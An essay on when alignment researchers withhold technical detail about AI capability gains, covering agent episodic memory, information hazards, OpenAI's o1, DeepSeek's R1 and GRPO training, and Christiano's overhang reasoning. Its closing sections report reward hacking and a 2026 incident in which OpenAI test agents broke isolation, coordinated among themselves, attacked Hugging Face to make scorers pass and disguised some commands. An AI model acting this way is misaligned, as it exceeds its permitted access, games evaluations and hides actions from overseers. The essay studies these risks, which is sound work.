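# Withholding technical detail about AI capability improvements: the case for it, the costs, and how alignment researchers decide

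## The episodic memory case and the argument for withholding

Some AI safety researchers withhold technical detail about ways to make AI systems more capable, meaning enough detail for a competent team to reproduce a method. A system's capabilities are what it can do, whether or not it does what people want. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and it often overlaps with capabilities research. Anyone who wants to know how a future system could go wrong has to think about how engineers will build it, and may discover how to build a better one. Publishing that idea may speed up the development of systems that nobody yet knows how to make safe, but withholding it deprives other safety researchers of the idea and prevents anyone from checking the claims that rest on it.

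Seth Herd faced this choice in public around December 2024. Herd is an alignment researcher who had previously spent about twenty years in computational neuroscience, which uses computer models to study the brain. Someone had asked on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, *What are the strongest arguments for very short timelines*. Timelines here are forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, will arrive. The asker had seen many people give early dates but few give a model to support them.

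Herd answered by going through the mental abilities that language models lacked and estimating how hard each would be to add. He thought getting a model to act towards a goal was almost trivial. He said episodic memory, a store of particular past experiences that a system can search and reuse, was less trivial but still fairly easy to improve, since hardly anyone had put effort into the existing versions. He then wrote, "I'll say no more publicly; DM me for details." His only hint about direction was that further work would probably build on things language models already do well. He added that he was mentioning even this much only because others could work it out again without a doctorate in computational neuroscience.

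His reason for silence, in the same answer, is that "convincing predictions are also blueprints for progress." His reason for speaking is that he had come to think it more important for alignment researchers to take short timelines seriously than to hide knowledge that other teams would soon rederive.

Nathan Helm-Burger, who had argued for several years that AGI would come in about 2027, also admitted in the same thread to being one of those annoying people who won't give their full reasons in public. He too referred to private discussions.

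Herd expected AI that acts and learns on its own within five years, perhaps fewer, because he thought episodic memory would let language models learn more as people do. He argued that people seldom master a long task by attempting it repeatedly. They ask someone how to do it and remember the answer, or form theories and test them, and they catch their own mistakes as they go. He thought a language model with decent episodic memory could do the same and decide for itself what was worth learning.

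### How an agent remembers

A language model takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows, then stops. A language model agent is a language model run in a loop by a surrounding program. The program gives the model a goal and some tools, such as a web browser, and prompts it for the next action. It then carries out that action, adds the result to the text and prompts the model again. Herd's description of the technique is only slightly longer than this one.

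The model keeps what it learns about a task in its context window, the text it can process at one time. Its weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay fixed while it works, so it loses what it learned when a session ends and the text is cleared. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as saying that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". Osmani's *Long-running Agents* repeats the company's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no knowledge of the previous shift.

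A bigger context window is of limited help. Osmani points out that even a window of a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) fills up on a long job, and the model's performance starts to decline well before the window is full.

The simplest published remedy has four steps. First, the program around the agent records an episode, usually as a short text describing the task, what the agent did, and how it turned out. Next, it indexes the record by computing an embedding, a list of numbers built so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a new task arrives, the program computes its embedding and retrieves the stored episodes with the closest embeddings. Finally, it pastes those episodes into the context window along with the new task, and the model reads them like any other text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out this design, with a database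 of embeddings and a fixed number *k* of episodes to fetch. The store can hold successes, which serve as worked examples, and failures with a note on what caused them.

Suppose a user asks an agent to order a hairbrush, and the shop's website rejects the order three times before the agent discovers that it must enter a postcode before putting anything in the basket. A week later, the user wants a comb from the same shop. An agent without memory repeats the same three failures, while an agent with memory has a note that checkout failed three times for the hairbrush and worked when it entered the postcode first.

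The retrieval step is a matter of arithmetic. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two will do for an illustration. Say the hairbrush episode has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), an older episode about buying printer paper elsewhere has (1, 0), and one about summarising a news story has (−0.6, 0.8). The request for a comb comes out as (0.6, 0.8). A common way to score similarity, when all the lists have the same overall length, is to multiply the first numbers together, multiply the second numbers together, and add:

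| Stored episode | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the hairbrush | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.96 |
| Buying printer paper | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.60 |
| Summarising a news story | 0.6 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.28 |

If *k* is one, the program fetches only the hairbrush note. The model reads it, enters the postcode first, and the order goes through. The model's weights are the same as they were a week earlier. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) sets *k* to five and stores a critique of the reasoning with each past case, so the agent sees the earlier example and the critique together.

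An episodic memory system can be designed well or badly, and one design choice is what the agent should search for. Herd's April 2023 post, *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, illustrates this with an agent trying to order a hairbrush online. If the agent can find a hairbrush but can't complete the order, the useful memories are of orders on similar websites. If it can't find a hairbrush, the useful memories are those in which the item had another name or appeared only as a picture. An extra call to the model, asking which part of the task is hard, lets the agent choose between the two searches. The designer also has to decide which events to record and how much of their context to store.

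How far the simple version falls short of human memory depends on which properties we require of it. Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list five that an agent's episodic memory should have. Memories should last as long as the agent runs, and the agent should be able to reason about them explicitly. A single exposure should be enough to form a memory. Each memory should concern one particular occasion and include its context, such as when and why it happened and who was involved.

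By their assessment, the plain retrieval just described meets the requirements for lasting storage and explicit reasoning, may not meet the next two, and does not meet the requirement for context. They also want a consolidation process that would move what the agent has learned from its stored episodes into the model's weights, partly because an external store eventually runs out of room. Their test case is an agent that helps maintain Linux, an operating system with more than 40 million lines of code and decades of arguments about them. The agent would have to keep absorbing that history without becoming slower or more expensive to run with each new text.

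The gap did not close quickly after Herd's comment, either. Research groups have published many memory systems, yet *REMem* (2026), which presents one of them, still describes agents' memory as mainly semantic, meaning that it stores general facts not tied to particular occasions. Herd did not specify in his comment which of the four steps his improvement concerned, or whether it concerned any of them.

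### Infohazards, exfohazards and capability externalities

Herd attributed his reticence to "infohazards", a word that people use in two senses. The broad sense comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information. In ordinary use, the word has come to mean the information itself rather than the risk. Bostrom stated that he aimed to catalogue these hazards, not to assess how common the harms are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

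Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field of AI alignment, objected to the breadth of this in *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info*. He wanted to keep "infohazard" for information that the hearer would rather not hear, such as the ending of a novel. Reading the genetic sequence of smallpox doesn't harm the reader, and someone who knows a dangerous secret may even profit by it, but everyone is worse off if many people know. After a reader's suggestion, he settled on "exfohazard" for this second kind of information. *Can knowledge hurt you*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, matches the new word with Anders Sandberg's older term, "external information hazards". One commenter on Yudkowsky's post replied that people in biodefence already use "infohazard" in Bostrom's sense, and that information which harms the knower hardly ever comes up.

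A better method for agent memory is an exfohazard, if it is a hazard at all. The developer who learns it can build a better product, and any harm would come later and fall on everyone, if more capable systems arrive before anyone can make them safe.

A capability externality is a gain in AI capabilities that safety work produces as a side effect. The term, borrowed from economics, fits because the researcher who publishes bears little of the harm. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika warned that naive attempts to advance safety can backfire. They asked researchers to consider how their work affects the balance between safety and capabilities, since a method that advances both may leave the world no safer. Herd's forecast is a fairly pure case. He wanted alignment researchers to see what was coming, and any help to the people building it would have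 been a by-product. He could not easily have avoided giving that help, because the mechanism that makes a forecast believable is also the part an engineer could use.

### The argument in five premises

Herd's remarks contain pieces of an argument for withholding and never set it out whole. In full it needs five premises.

1. The detail tells capable teams something they can use. Bostrom's example is the bomb: the bare idea of using a fission reaction may be all the guidance that a well-prepared developer needs. For agent memory the question is whether a team that already has engineers, models and money would build something better, or build it sooner, for having read the description.

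2. Faster progress in capabilities raises the risk. The usual thought is that alignment research needs time, and that anything which brings powerful systems forward leaves it less.

3. Others would not find the idea soon. The time until they would is the rediscovery lag, and it sets a ceiling on the delay that one person's silence can buy.

4. Alignment research loses less from the silence than safety gains by it. Other safety researchers might have used the method to study how memory changes an agent's behaviour, or to prepare for systems that have it, or simply to check whether the forecast was any good.

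5. The person who holds the idea can judge all this, and can keep the secret. The holder has to estimate what competitors already know and how dangerous the idea is, usually alone and without being able to ask around, and then has to rely on everyone who hears it in confidence.

The conclusion is that the holder should keep the detail back.

The first three premises combine roughly by multiplication. The safety gained by withholding a detail depends on how much it would help a capable team, how long that team would otherwise go without it, and how much risk each month of earlier arrival adds. If any of these is close to zero, so is the gain. Withholding an idea that would transform the field delays it by only about a month if three other groups will have it by then. The added risk could even be negative if progress along a particular route made AI safer, in which case publishing would be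 the cautious choice. The fourth premise weighs the gain against the downside of withholding. The fifth concerns the person making the judgment, and it can fail even when the other four hold, since if the secret leaks, alignment researchers have given something up for very little added safety.

Herd accepts the first premise; his line about blueprints is a version of it. He doubts the third most openly. He expected the whole approach to become obvious to any team that thought seriously about how to get from existing models to really useful ones, and he saw more and more talented teams doing that. "We should not bet on their incompetence," he wrote. He also doubts the fourth, because he thinks it matters more for alignment researchers to have a realistic view of timelines than to hide what they know. He was already moving toward this view in the 2023 post, where he conceded that staying silent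 had kept him from thinking the approach through.

His doubt about the second premise is narrower and comes mostly from the same 2023 post. Agents built around language models state their goals in English and do much of their thinking in it, so people can read and correct them. Herd acknowledged that work on such agents might bring AGI closer, which he called a downside, but he thought the benefit to alignment might be larger. This claim is about one route to AGI and doesn't imply that speed in general is harmless. In the later comment he still called fast timelines extremely dangerous, though he believed that possible routes to alignment exist.

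Herd's refusal to describe the idea is in some tension with his insistence that others will soon think of it. The two are consistent if even a short delay is worth having, or if he was less sure that the third premise fails than his phrasing suggests. It's unclear from his comment which explanation is right. He wrote almost nothing about the fifth premise. He admitted that he was biased, "just like everyone else", but he meant his predictions about AI, not his sense of what is safe to publish. He also invited anyone who was curious to message him, which left him to decide case by case whom to trust with the answer.

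## How much each level of detail gives away

Herd told his readers that agents lacked good episodic memory, that improving it would be fairly easy, and very roughly where the improvement would come from, but gave no more detail than that. The first premise is that technical detail gives capable teams something they can use, and whether that's true depends on how much a researcher discloses. Disclosure has six natural levels: that a gap exists, that someone can close it, the direction to look in, measured results, the mechanism, and the code.

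### Agent memory at six levels

Suppose a researcher has found a change to the retrieval step that makes agents much better at using past experience. If she says only that agents forget things, a competent team learns nothing, because its customers already complain about that. She gives away a little more if she ranks the problem against others, for instance by saying that poor memory is what holds back agents' other abilities. If she adds that she has solved the problem, the team still has no design, but it has more reason to look for one.

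Knowing which direction to look in shortens the search. Suppose the team has forty untried ideas, ten for each of the four steps of recording, indexing, retrieving and pasting in. Only one works, and each takes a week to test. If the team tests them in random order, it needs 20.5 weeks on average to find the one that works. If the researcher reveals that the gain is in retrieval, the average falls to 5.5 weeks. Herd gave a much vaguer hint when he suggested building on what language models already do well, which most teams would try anyway.

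The team can use measured results to see how much it stands to gain and to test its own attempts. The results can also accidentally reveal the direction. If the improved agent does better only on tasks where the old one got stuck halfway, an attentive reader will guess that the new agent searches its memory for the difficult part of the task.

The mechanism itself may fit in a sentence. In Herd's 2023 hairbrush example, it is to ask the model which part of the task is hard and then search for memories of that part. An engineer could try this in an afternoon, but would still have to choose how to word the prompts, how many episodes to fetch, and when to skip the search. The code includes those choices, so it saves a competent team some weeks and gives a weak team something it might never have managed to build.

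The biosecurity post *We summarized the top info hazard articles* similarly separates dangerous concepts from implementation details, because some people lack the idea and others have it but can't carry it out. Leading AI companies usually have enough people who can implement an idea, so they get most of the value by the time they know the mechanism.

The six levels don't form a strict ranking, though. Striking results shared without the method can influence a rival more than a hint about research direction from someone who has no results.

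### Data, ideas, attention and templates

Four of the types in Bostrom's catalogue describe what a rival can learn at these levels of detail. His examples of these four come from outside AI, but each has an obvious AI counterpart.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In AI, a model's weights or a complete set of training settings would count. An idea hazard can arise without such detail. For example, one sentence is enough to suggest rewarding a model only when its final answer is correct and letting it find its own way of reasoning.

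An attention hazard arises when someone points to information that is already public. Difficult work offers too many avenues to explore, so a tip about which one looks promising saves a lot of searching. Herd's comment is mostly an attention hazard, since designs for agent memory were already in print and he picked them out as a neglected area to work on. A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy, including a way of organising work that nobody has written down. One AI company might notice that another has separate teams for writing test questions, building automatic graders and running the training, and adopt the same arrangement.

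Bostrom also warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because a rival who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable. During the Second World War, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin urging work on an atomic bomb, and one of his arguments was that papers on fission had suddenly disappeared from Western journals. Herd's "I'll say no more publicly" is similar but much weaker evidence of a valuable idea, because anyone can hint at secret knowledge on a forum, whereas a whole field of physicists doesn't stop publishing without a reason.

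### Why a result helps without a method

According to Bostrom, simply demonstrating that something is possible can raise the chance that others will replicate it. Part of the reason is that research teams give up. After several failures, a team has to decide whether its approach is wrong or the goal is impossible.

Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that a workable method exists, and that if one does, each serious attempt has a 20% chance of finding it. The team then fails five times. The probability of five straight failures is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, if a method exists, and 1 if none does. The team should therefore lower its estimate that a method exists from 50% to 0.33 / (0.33 + 1), or about 25%. Its next attempt has only a 5% chance of success (20% of 25%), so a sensible manager might cancel the project.

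Now suppose a competitor has demonstrated a working version. The team knows that a method exists, so after the same five failures the sixth attempt still has a 20% chance of success. That is four times the chance it would have had without the announcement, even though the announcement revealed nothing about the method.

All of this requires the team to believe the announcement. A company can convince them by letting the public use its product, but an individual who posts an opinion mostly can't.

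### o1 and R1

The best-documented case is that of reasoning models, language models that work through a problem in a long written chain of thought before answering. OpenAI announced one called o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version the same day. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported many results. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o.

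OpenAI also gave a direction. It said it had improved the model's chain of thought with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making its behaviour more likely when it earns a reward. It published charts in which accuracy rose steadily with more computing power, both during training and while answering. It also published the chains of thought for a handful of problems, and described the model correcting its own mistakes and changing approach when stuck.

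OpenAI did not disclose what earned o1 a reward, which problems it trained on, or which algorithm it used. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed them a summary instead. This was partly for safety, because OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor chains that it had not trained to look acceptable, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered result. It also cited "competitive advantage." Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that developers paid for the hidden text without seeing it. In October OpenAI posted a talk, also titled *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), in which three contributors to o1 discussed in general terms how reinforcement learning had shaped its reasoning.

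As *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a smaller preview of its own reasoning model that November. The full model, R1, followed in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI's announcement. R1 scored 79.8% on the same AIME problems, and DeepSeek reported 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on its method, so outsiders can see what a rival to OpenAI had to work out for itself.

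The central choice was how to reward the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that was rewarded for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the right markers, both of which a program could check by rule. The researchers avoided using another neural network to grade the reasoning, because a model in training tends to learn to exploit such a grader.

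The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question 16 times and compares the answers with one another. An answer's advantage, which sets how strongly training favours or discourages it, is

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, with right answers scored 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. GRPO does not need a second model to predict how well an answer would do, whereas an older algorithm needed one about as large as the first. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

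DeepSeek also tried some approaches that failed. It tried grading each step of the reasoning separately, but steps were hard to define and hard to judge. It tried tree search, which had worked for the board game Go, but text has far too many possible continuations. It ran its reinforcement learning on two small models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but they made no meaningful progress on AIME, and their answers got longer and more repetitive. The large gains came only with bigger models. Even then, R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was hard to read, so the team added further rounds of training to produce R1.

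One result explains why OpenAI's rivals would have liked to see its raw chains of thought. Guo and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate about 800,000 samples produced with R1. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6% on AIME, while one of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. For a developer of small models, then, R1's outputs were more useful than the method used to train it. DeepSeek admits that the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not include them deliberately. Those answers are unlikely to have included many of o1's raw chains of thought, since OpenAI had shown so few.

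The available evidence doesn't show that OpenAI's announcement of o1 prompted the work that led to DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek's researchers had introduced GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1. Their R1 paper also reports that a mathematical model released in August 2024 scored 22.3% on AIME after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary version. The paper describes this as "prior to the launch" of o1, but the phrase may refer only to the model's release and not to the experiment. If the experiment also came before o1, DeepSeek already had evidence that the approach worked, and the announcement may only have led the company to spend more on it.

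Whichever story is right, hiding the method did not hold DeepSeek back for long, though it may have caused some delay. Nobody knows whether DeepSeek would have needed four months or one if OpenAI had published its reward and its failed experiments. The secrecy presumably hindered less capable teams more, since DeepSeek already had a very large base model and the engineers to train it. People also remember this case because the rival succeeded. A company that read the same announcement and got nowhere had little reason to publish a paper about it, so this one pair of companies is weak evidence of the usual lag between leaders and followers.

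DeepSeek's own disclosure went much further. It covered the mechanism, many of the settings and the dead ends. Knowing the dead ends helps a rival as a hint about direction does, by narrowing the search. The licence also allowed others to train new models on R1's outputs. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team later clarified more technical details, including the kinds of training data, in response to reviewers' comments on its submission to the journal *Nature*. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, welcomed this because it is very hard to evaluate whether a system poses risks without such openness.

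### One piece of a puzzle

A common argument for worrying less about sharing technical detail is that a single component does nothing without the rest. A better memory method or reward function won't produce AGI by itself.

If a system can't work until it has all its parts, publishing one part early speeds it up only if that part would otherwise have been found last. Suppose a system needs three parts, which researchers would otherwise find in one, two and four years. Publishing the four-year part today would bring the system forward by two years, while publishing the two-year part wouldn't bring it forward at all. But nobody can be sure beforehand which part will come last, and a part that seems to have no use now may become useful once the others are found.

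Reinforcement learning achieved little on DeepSeek's small models and a great deal on larger ones, so someone who had judged the idea by the early trials would have called it harmless. *We summarized the top info hazard articles* lists as a separate danger that information that is safe today can become dangerous after a later advance. The people who make that advance need not have heard of the idea, since companies were building larger models anyway.

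How much a core idea gives away depends partly on how hard the remaining work is. *The problem with infohazards as a concept*, a LessWrong post, links to an essay in which the researcher Beren Millidge argues that the AI safety community keeps too much secret, though he makes an exception for something like a completely new technique that speeds up training a hundredfold. In the comments, one side argues that scientific fields grow from a few compact ideas, and that anyone who gets such an idea can work out the rest through routine effort. The other side replies that the routine effort matters more than the theory, since deep learning advanced through more computing power and data while the theory lagged behind.

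Claude Shannon founded information theory in the 1940s, and his defenders say that nobody else was close to his central results. They contrast this with the transistor, whose inventors worried that an outside group would get there first. A leaked idea matters much more in a field where nobody else is close to finding it than in one where others may soon find it themselves.

The point about routine effort is less reassuring when the reader is a large AI company. Such a company employs hundreds of people who are good at that work, and it may lack only the idea. Agent memory is close to this situation. Companies already sell agents built from existing models, tools and surrounding programs, so a better memory would go straight into a working product.

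### Work that nobody reads

Some alignment theorists rely on a different defence, known as "nobody cares". Most research papers have very few readers. Engineers who build AI systems have learned to ignore clever ideas until someone shows them working, because most fail in practice and the rest take months of further work. On this view, theorists can publish freely if they have no following outside alignment, produce no impressive demonstration, and withhold anything that would directly improve capabilities. One advocate guessed that publishing every insight needed to build a system, without a demonstration, would shorten the time until strangers built it by perhaps a fifth.

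That figure is only a guess about typical readers. Critics worry about a few pioneers who work on ideas years before they become fashionable. They know what they need, so they search the obscure literature for it and can recognise it without a demonstration. The same advocate conceded that the defence is weaker against them.

The defence that a post is too obscure to do harm has a problem, because work that nobody reads can't help alignment either. Its supporters answer that other alignment researchers know which questions to ask and will find the work, while companies chasing capabilities won't. That may hold for a while, but if the author becomes well known or the field grows, people will go back to the old posts, and the ones most worth rereading will be those that turned out to be right. Developers also train language models on huge quantities of text from the web, so an obscure post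 can influence a model even if no engineer ever opens it.

*What just happened?*, a forum post, argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing the frontier of AI capabilities over the past decade. If so, that is evidence against assuming that safety research in general goes unnoticed. But the post is largely about work that helped the three leading AGI companies, so it barely weakens the narrower claim that obscure theory, written for a few dozen colleagues, goes unnoticed.

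That narrower claim doesn't cover a method for agent memory. Such a method would improve capabilities directly, and there is almost no gap between theory and practice, since an engineer can add it to an existing agent and see within days whether it helps. Even if the researcher doesn't make a demonstration, any of her readers can.

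## Does faster capability progress raise the risk?

The usual argument for the second premise is that safety takes calendar time. A researcher needs months to run an experiment, learn that it was the wrong one and run a better one. A government needs years to pass a law and hire people to enforce it. Faster AI progress doesn't speed up either process much, so if a published memory method brings dangerous systems forward by a month, people have a month less to prepare for them. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* adds that a later arrival gives people who work on AI risk more time to build up resources and work out what they should be doing.

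Many people in the industry accept some version of this. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, went further that month and proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

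One published idea is small compared with the pace of a whole industry, however, and some people doubt that speeding up is always harmful. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* collects their reasons. For instance, faster work now might make progress smoother or slow later progress, and safety work might go best just before dangerous systems arrive. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano turned such reasoning into a calculation.

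### Days lost now and days returned later

The calculation appears in Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team (later the independent evaluator METR) was testing language model agents and deciding how much to publish. He wanted the team to publish more, mainly because he thought companies and governments would take better precautions if they knew what AI could do. He also argued that speeding up agents does less harm than it seems to, and perhaps none.

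His argument depends on an overhang, meaning unused potential for improvement that developers can realise quickly once someone invests. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on making language models larger. If they were spending only millions on the agents built from those models, many easy improvements to agents would remain. Companies would eventually invest more in agents and make those improvements in a rush, when the underlying models were more powerful. Making some of the improvements earlier would leave fewer to be made all at once.

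Suppose AI is ten equal steps away from being dangerous. Each step takes 100 days until day 500, when funding increases, and 50 days after that. Developers finish five steps by day 500 and the other five by day 750. If someone publishes one of the steps today, developers are immediately 100 days ahead. They then finish six steps by day 500 and the remaining four by day 700. The lead shrinks from 100 days to 50 because each step takes only 50 days after funding increases.

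Christiano guessed at the same proportion: speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back about half a day later. Call the returned fraction *r*, and let *v* be the value of a later day for safety, compared with a day now. Speeding up by one day then changes the time available for safety, measured in present days, by

net effect = *rv* − 1.

Withholding an idea has the opposite effect. It gains a day now and costs *r* days later.

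He estimated *v* at about 2, and much higher in many cases. He expected that once AI systems are risky, far more people will work on the risk, and they will be able to study real failures in systems close to the ones they worry about. He also thought policy responds to advances in capabilities. He thought an extra day for policy in 2023 was much better than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

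| | *v* = 1 | *v* = 2 | *v* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| *r* = 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| *r* = 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

With his own guesses, the loss and the gain cancel exactly. But he was sympathetic to any value of *r* from 0 to 0.9. With *v* at 2, the result ranges from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days, so a researcher who accepts the formula could still defend almost any policy on publishing.

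The value of *r* also depends on the kind of progress. Christiano pointed out that *r* must average zero over all kinds, since bringing everything forward by a day, including money and chips, brings the end forward by exactly a day. Areas with little investment have an above-average *r* because they can expand easily later, and areas with a lot of investment have a below-average *r*. He thought *r* was probably above zero for software progress and well below zero for improvements in computing hardware. A negative *r* means that speeding up now causes further acceleration later. If *r* is −0.2 and *v* is 2, a day's acceleration amounts to a loss of 1.4 days.

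Christiano tentatively guessed that better agent design was good on balance, but he strongly discouraged anyone from pursuing it as safety work, partly because capabilities researchers were already looking for the same improvements. He thought that by 2023, accelerating AI as a whole was probably harmful.

### Whether the days really come back

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a forum post from August 2023, disputes a related claim by opponents of pausing large training runs, who say that companies would rush to catch up as soon as a pause ended. The post argues that progress enables further progress, and that during a pause companies would also order fewer chips, build less infrastructure and recruit fewer people, so they would need a long time to work through the backlog afterwards. It concludes that the pause would leave alignment researchers with less time at the critical stage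 only if companies cleared that backlog within months.

The reply works less well when a researcher withholds a single idea, such as one about agent memory, because chip production and hiring continue as before. The post acknowledges that a sharp catch-up would be less surprising if a pause suppressed only one input while the others continued at the same pace.

Another worry is that early gains compound, which would make *r* negative. This happens only if a discovery raises the growth rate of capabilities as well as their level. If capabilities double every year, a discovery that raises them by 20% without changing the growth rate brings every later milestone forward by log₂(1.2) years, or about three months. That lead stays the same even though the gap in capabilities keeps widening, so *r* is zero. A discovery could raise the growth rate by attracting investors. One commenter on Christiano's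 post described another way: people who work on agents now will learn how to build them, and will get more out of stronger models when those arrive.

Another commenter pointed out that the argument assumes the next jump in capabilities won't cause a catastrophe. If it does, any time regained later won't help.

### Agents built from readable steps

Christiano's other argument resembles Herd's view that people can read and correct an agent that thinks in English. Developers can reach a given level of ability by training a large model end to end, rewarding it for results and letting it find its own methods. They can also reach it with a weaker model if the surrounding program divides each task into steps that people understand.

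He thought the readable steps were much safer. At each step the model proposes what a sensible person might do next, so it would avoid plans people would find unacceptable. Developers don't have to define a measurable goal, which matters because of reward hacking, where a model earns its reward in a way its trainers didn't intend. Weaker models also seemed less prone to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because that serves some other goal. In 2023 he thought agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking.

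Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He said dividing tasks into readable parts hardly improved performance on anything, and that AutoGPT, the best-known agent of the time, did not work. He expected companies to train agents end to end on complicated, game-like environments, which would move the planning inside the model. He called this one of the worst ways AI could develop for anyone trying to align it. He still thought sharing information about capabilities was probably good.

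Christiano replied that models already did much better when they reasoned in writing, and that they had learned to do so by copying people. He predicted that the gap between how well models did when answering immediately and how well they did with written reasoning and tools would keep growing. He guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to how well agents worked, and that agents trained that way would still use steps that were at least superficially understandable. Another commenter supported him by citing Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, which did worse when its developers removed parts of the program surrounding its language model.

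Another objection was that once an agent can compete with human workers, companies have a strong incentive to improve it by any method that works, including methods that make it unreadable.

### What end-to-end training produced

Habryka was right about the training, since rewarding correct final answers produced large gains for R1-Zero on AIME. Christiano was right that written reasoning would become more important and stay roughly readable, although R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese made its reasoning harder to read.

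His hope about reward hacking has held up badly. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes how older systems mostly found tricks by trial and error, while recent models often reason about how someone will evaluate them and then deliberately take a misaligned action to score well.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had set up a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given problems that were impossible by mistake and were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was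 outside their assigned tasks. Christiano had expected the model's sense of what people find acceptable to prevent this kind of behaviour.

Training probably contributed to the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe their environment when the proper tools were missing or broken, and that some received rewards after doing so. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes persistence as valuable but warns that it can amplify misalignment. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, though some still slip through.

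The scale was also new. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that a typical published case from six months earlier involved a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. Most of the agents in the attack were trying to learn how the scorer worked, though Cotra had assumed before reading the evidence that they were trying to steal answers.

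The investigators could find that out because the agents' reasoning was readable and about 1,300 transcripts included it. But the reasoning helped only after the attack, and in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran. The cases METR saw were all small.

Christiano compared systems of equal ability, and the incident doesn't refute his comparison. A single opaque model that did the same things might have been harder to investigate. But the expectation that ability would come mainly from steps people had designed turned out to be wrong. Companies now combine such steps with end-to-end training, and anyone who publishes a better memory method helps improve that combination.

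Memory may be a partial exception, because it too can be readable or unreadable. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* contrasts the external notes that agents use now with methods that would store experience in the model's weights. One such method, Google Research's Titans, has a memory module that changes its own weights while the model is running. People can read an agent's notes, but they can't easily read its weights. If better notes made companies less eager to store memories in weights, publishing a way to improve the notes might make agents safer. But companies can pursue both, and the same essay describes training agents to manage their own context, which extends end-to-end training to note-taking.

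### When AI does the research

Agent design attracts far more money than it did in 2023, so by Christiano's rule its *r* should have fallen. AI that helps with AI research could lower *r* further.

In the ten-step example, the speed-up came on a fixed date, when the money arrived. Suppose it comes from AI instead. Each step takes 100 days until developers have finished five, and from then on AI does enough of the research to cut the time to 50 days. Without the publication, dangerous AI still arrives on day 750. If someone publishes a step today, developers reach the faster stage 100 days sooner, and dangerous AI arrives on day 650. None of those 100 days are recovered later, so *r* is zero, and no value of *v* can make up for it.

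Real progress depends on both money and AI, but AI's share is growing. METR concluded in November 2026 that AI had probably caused most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic. If better memory makes agents better researchers, it might add directly to AI's contribution, and *r* could then be negative.

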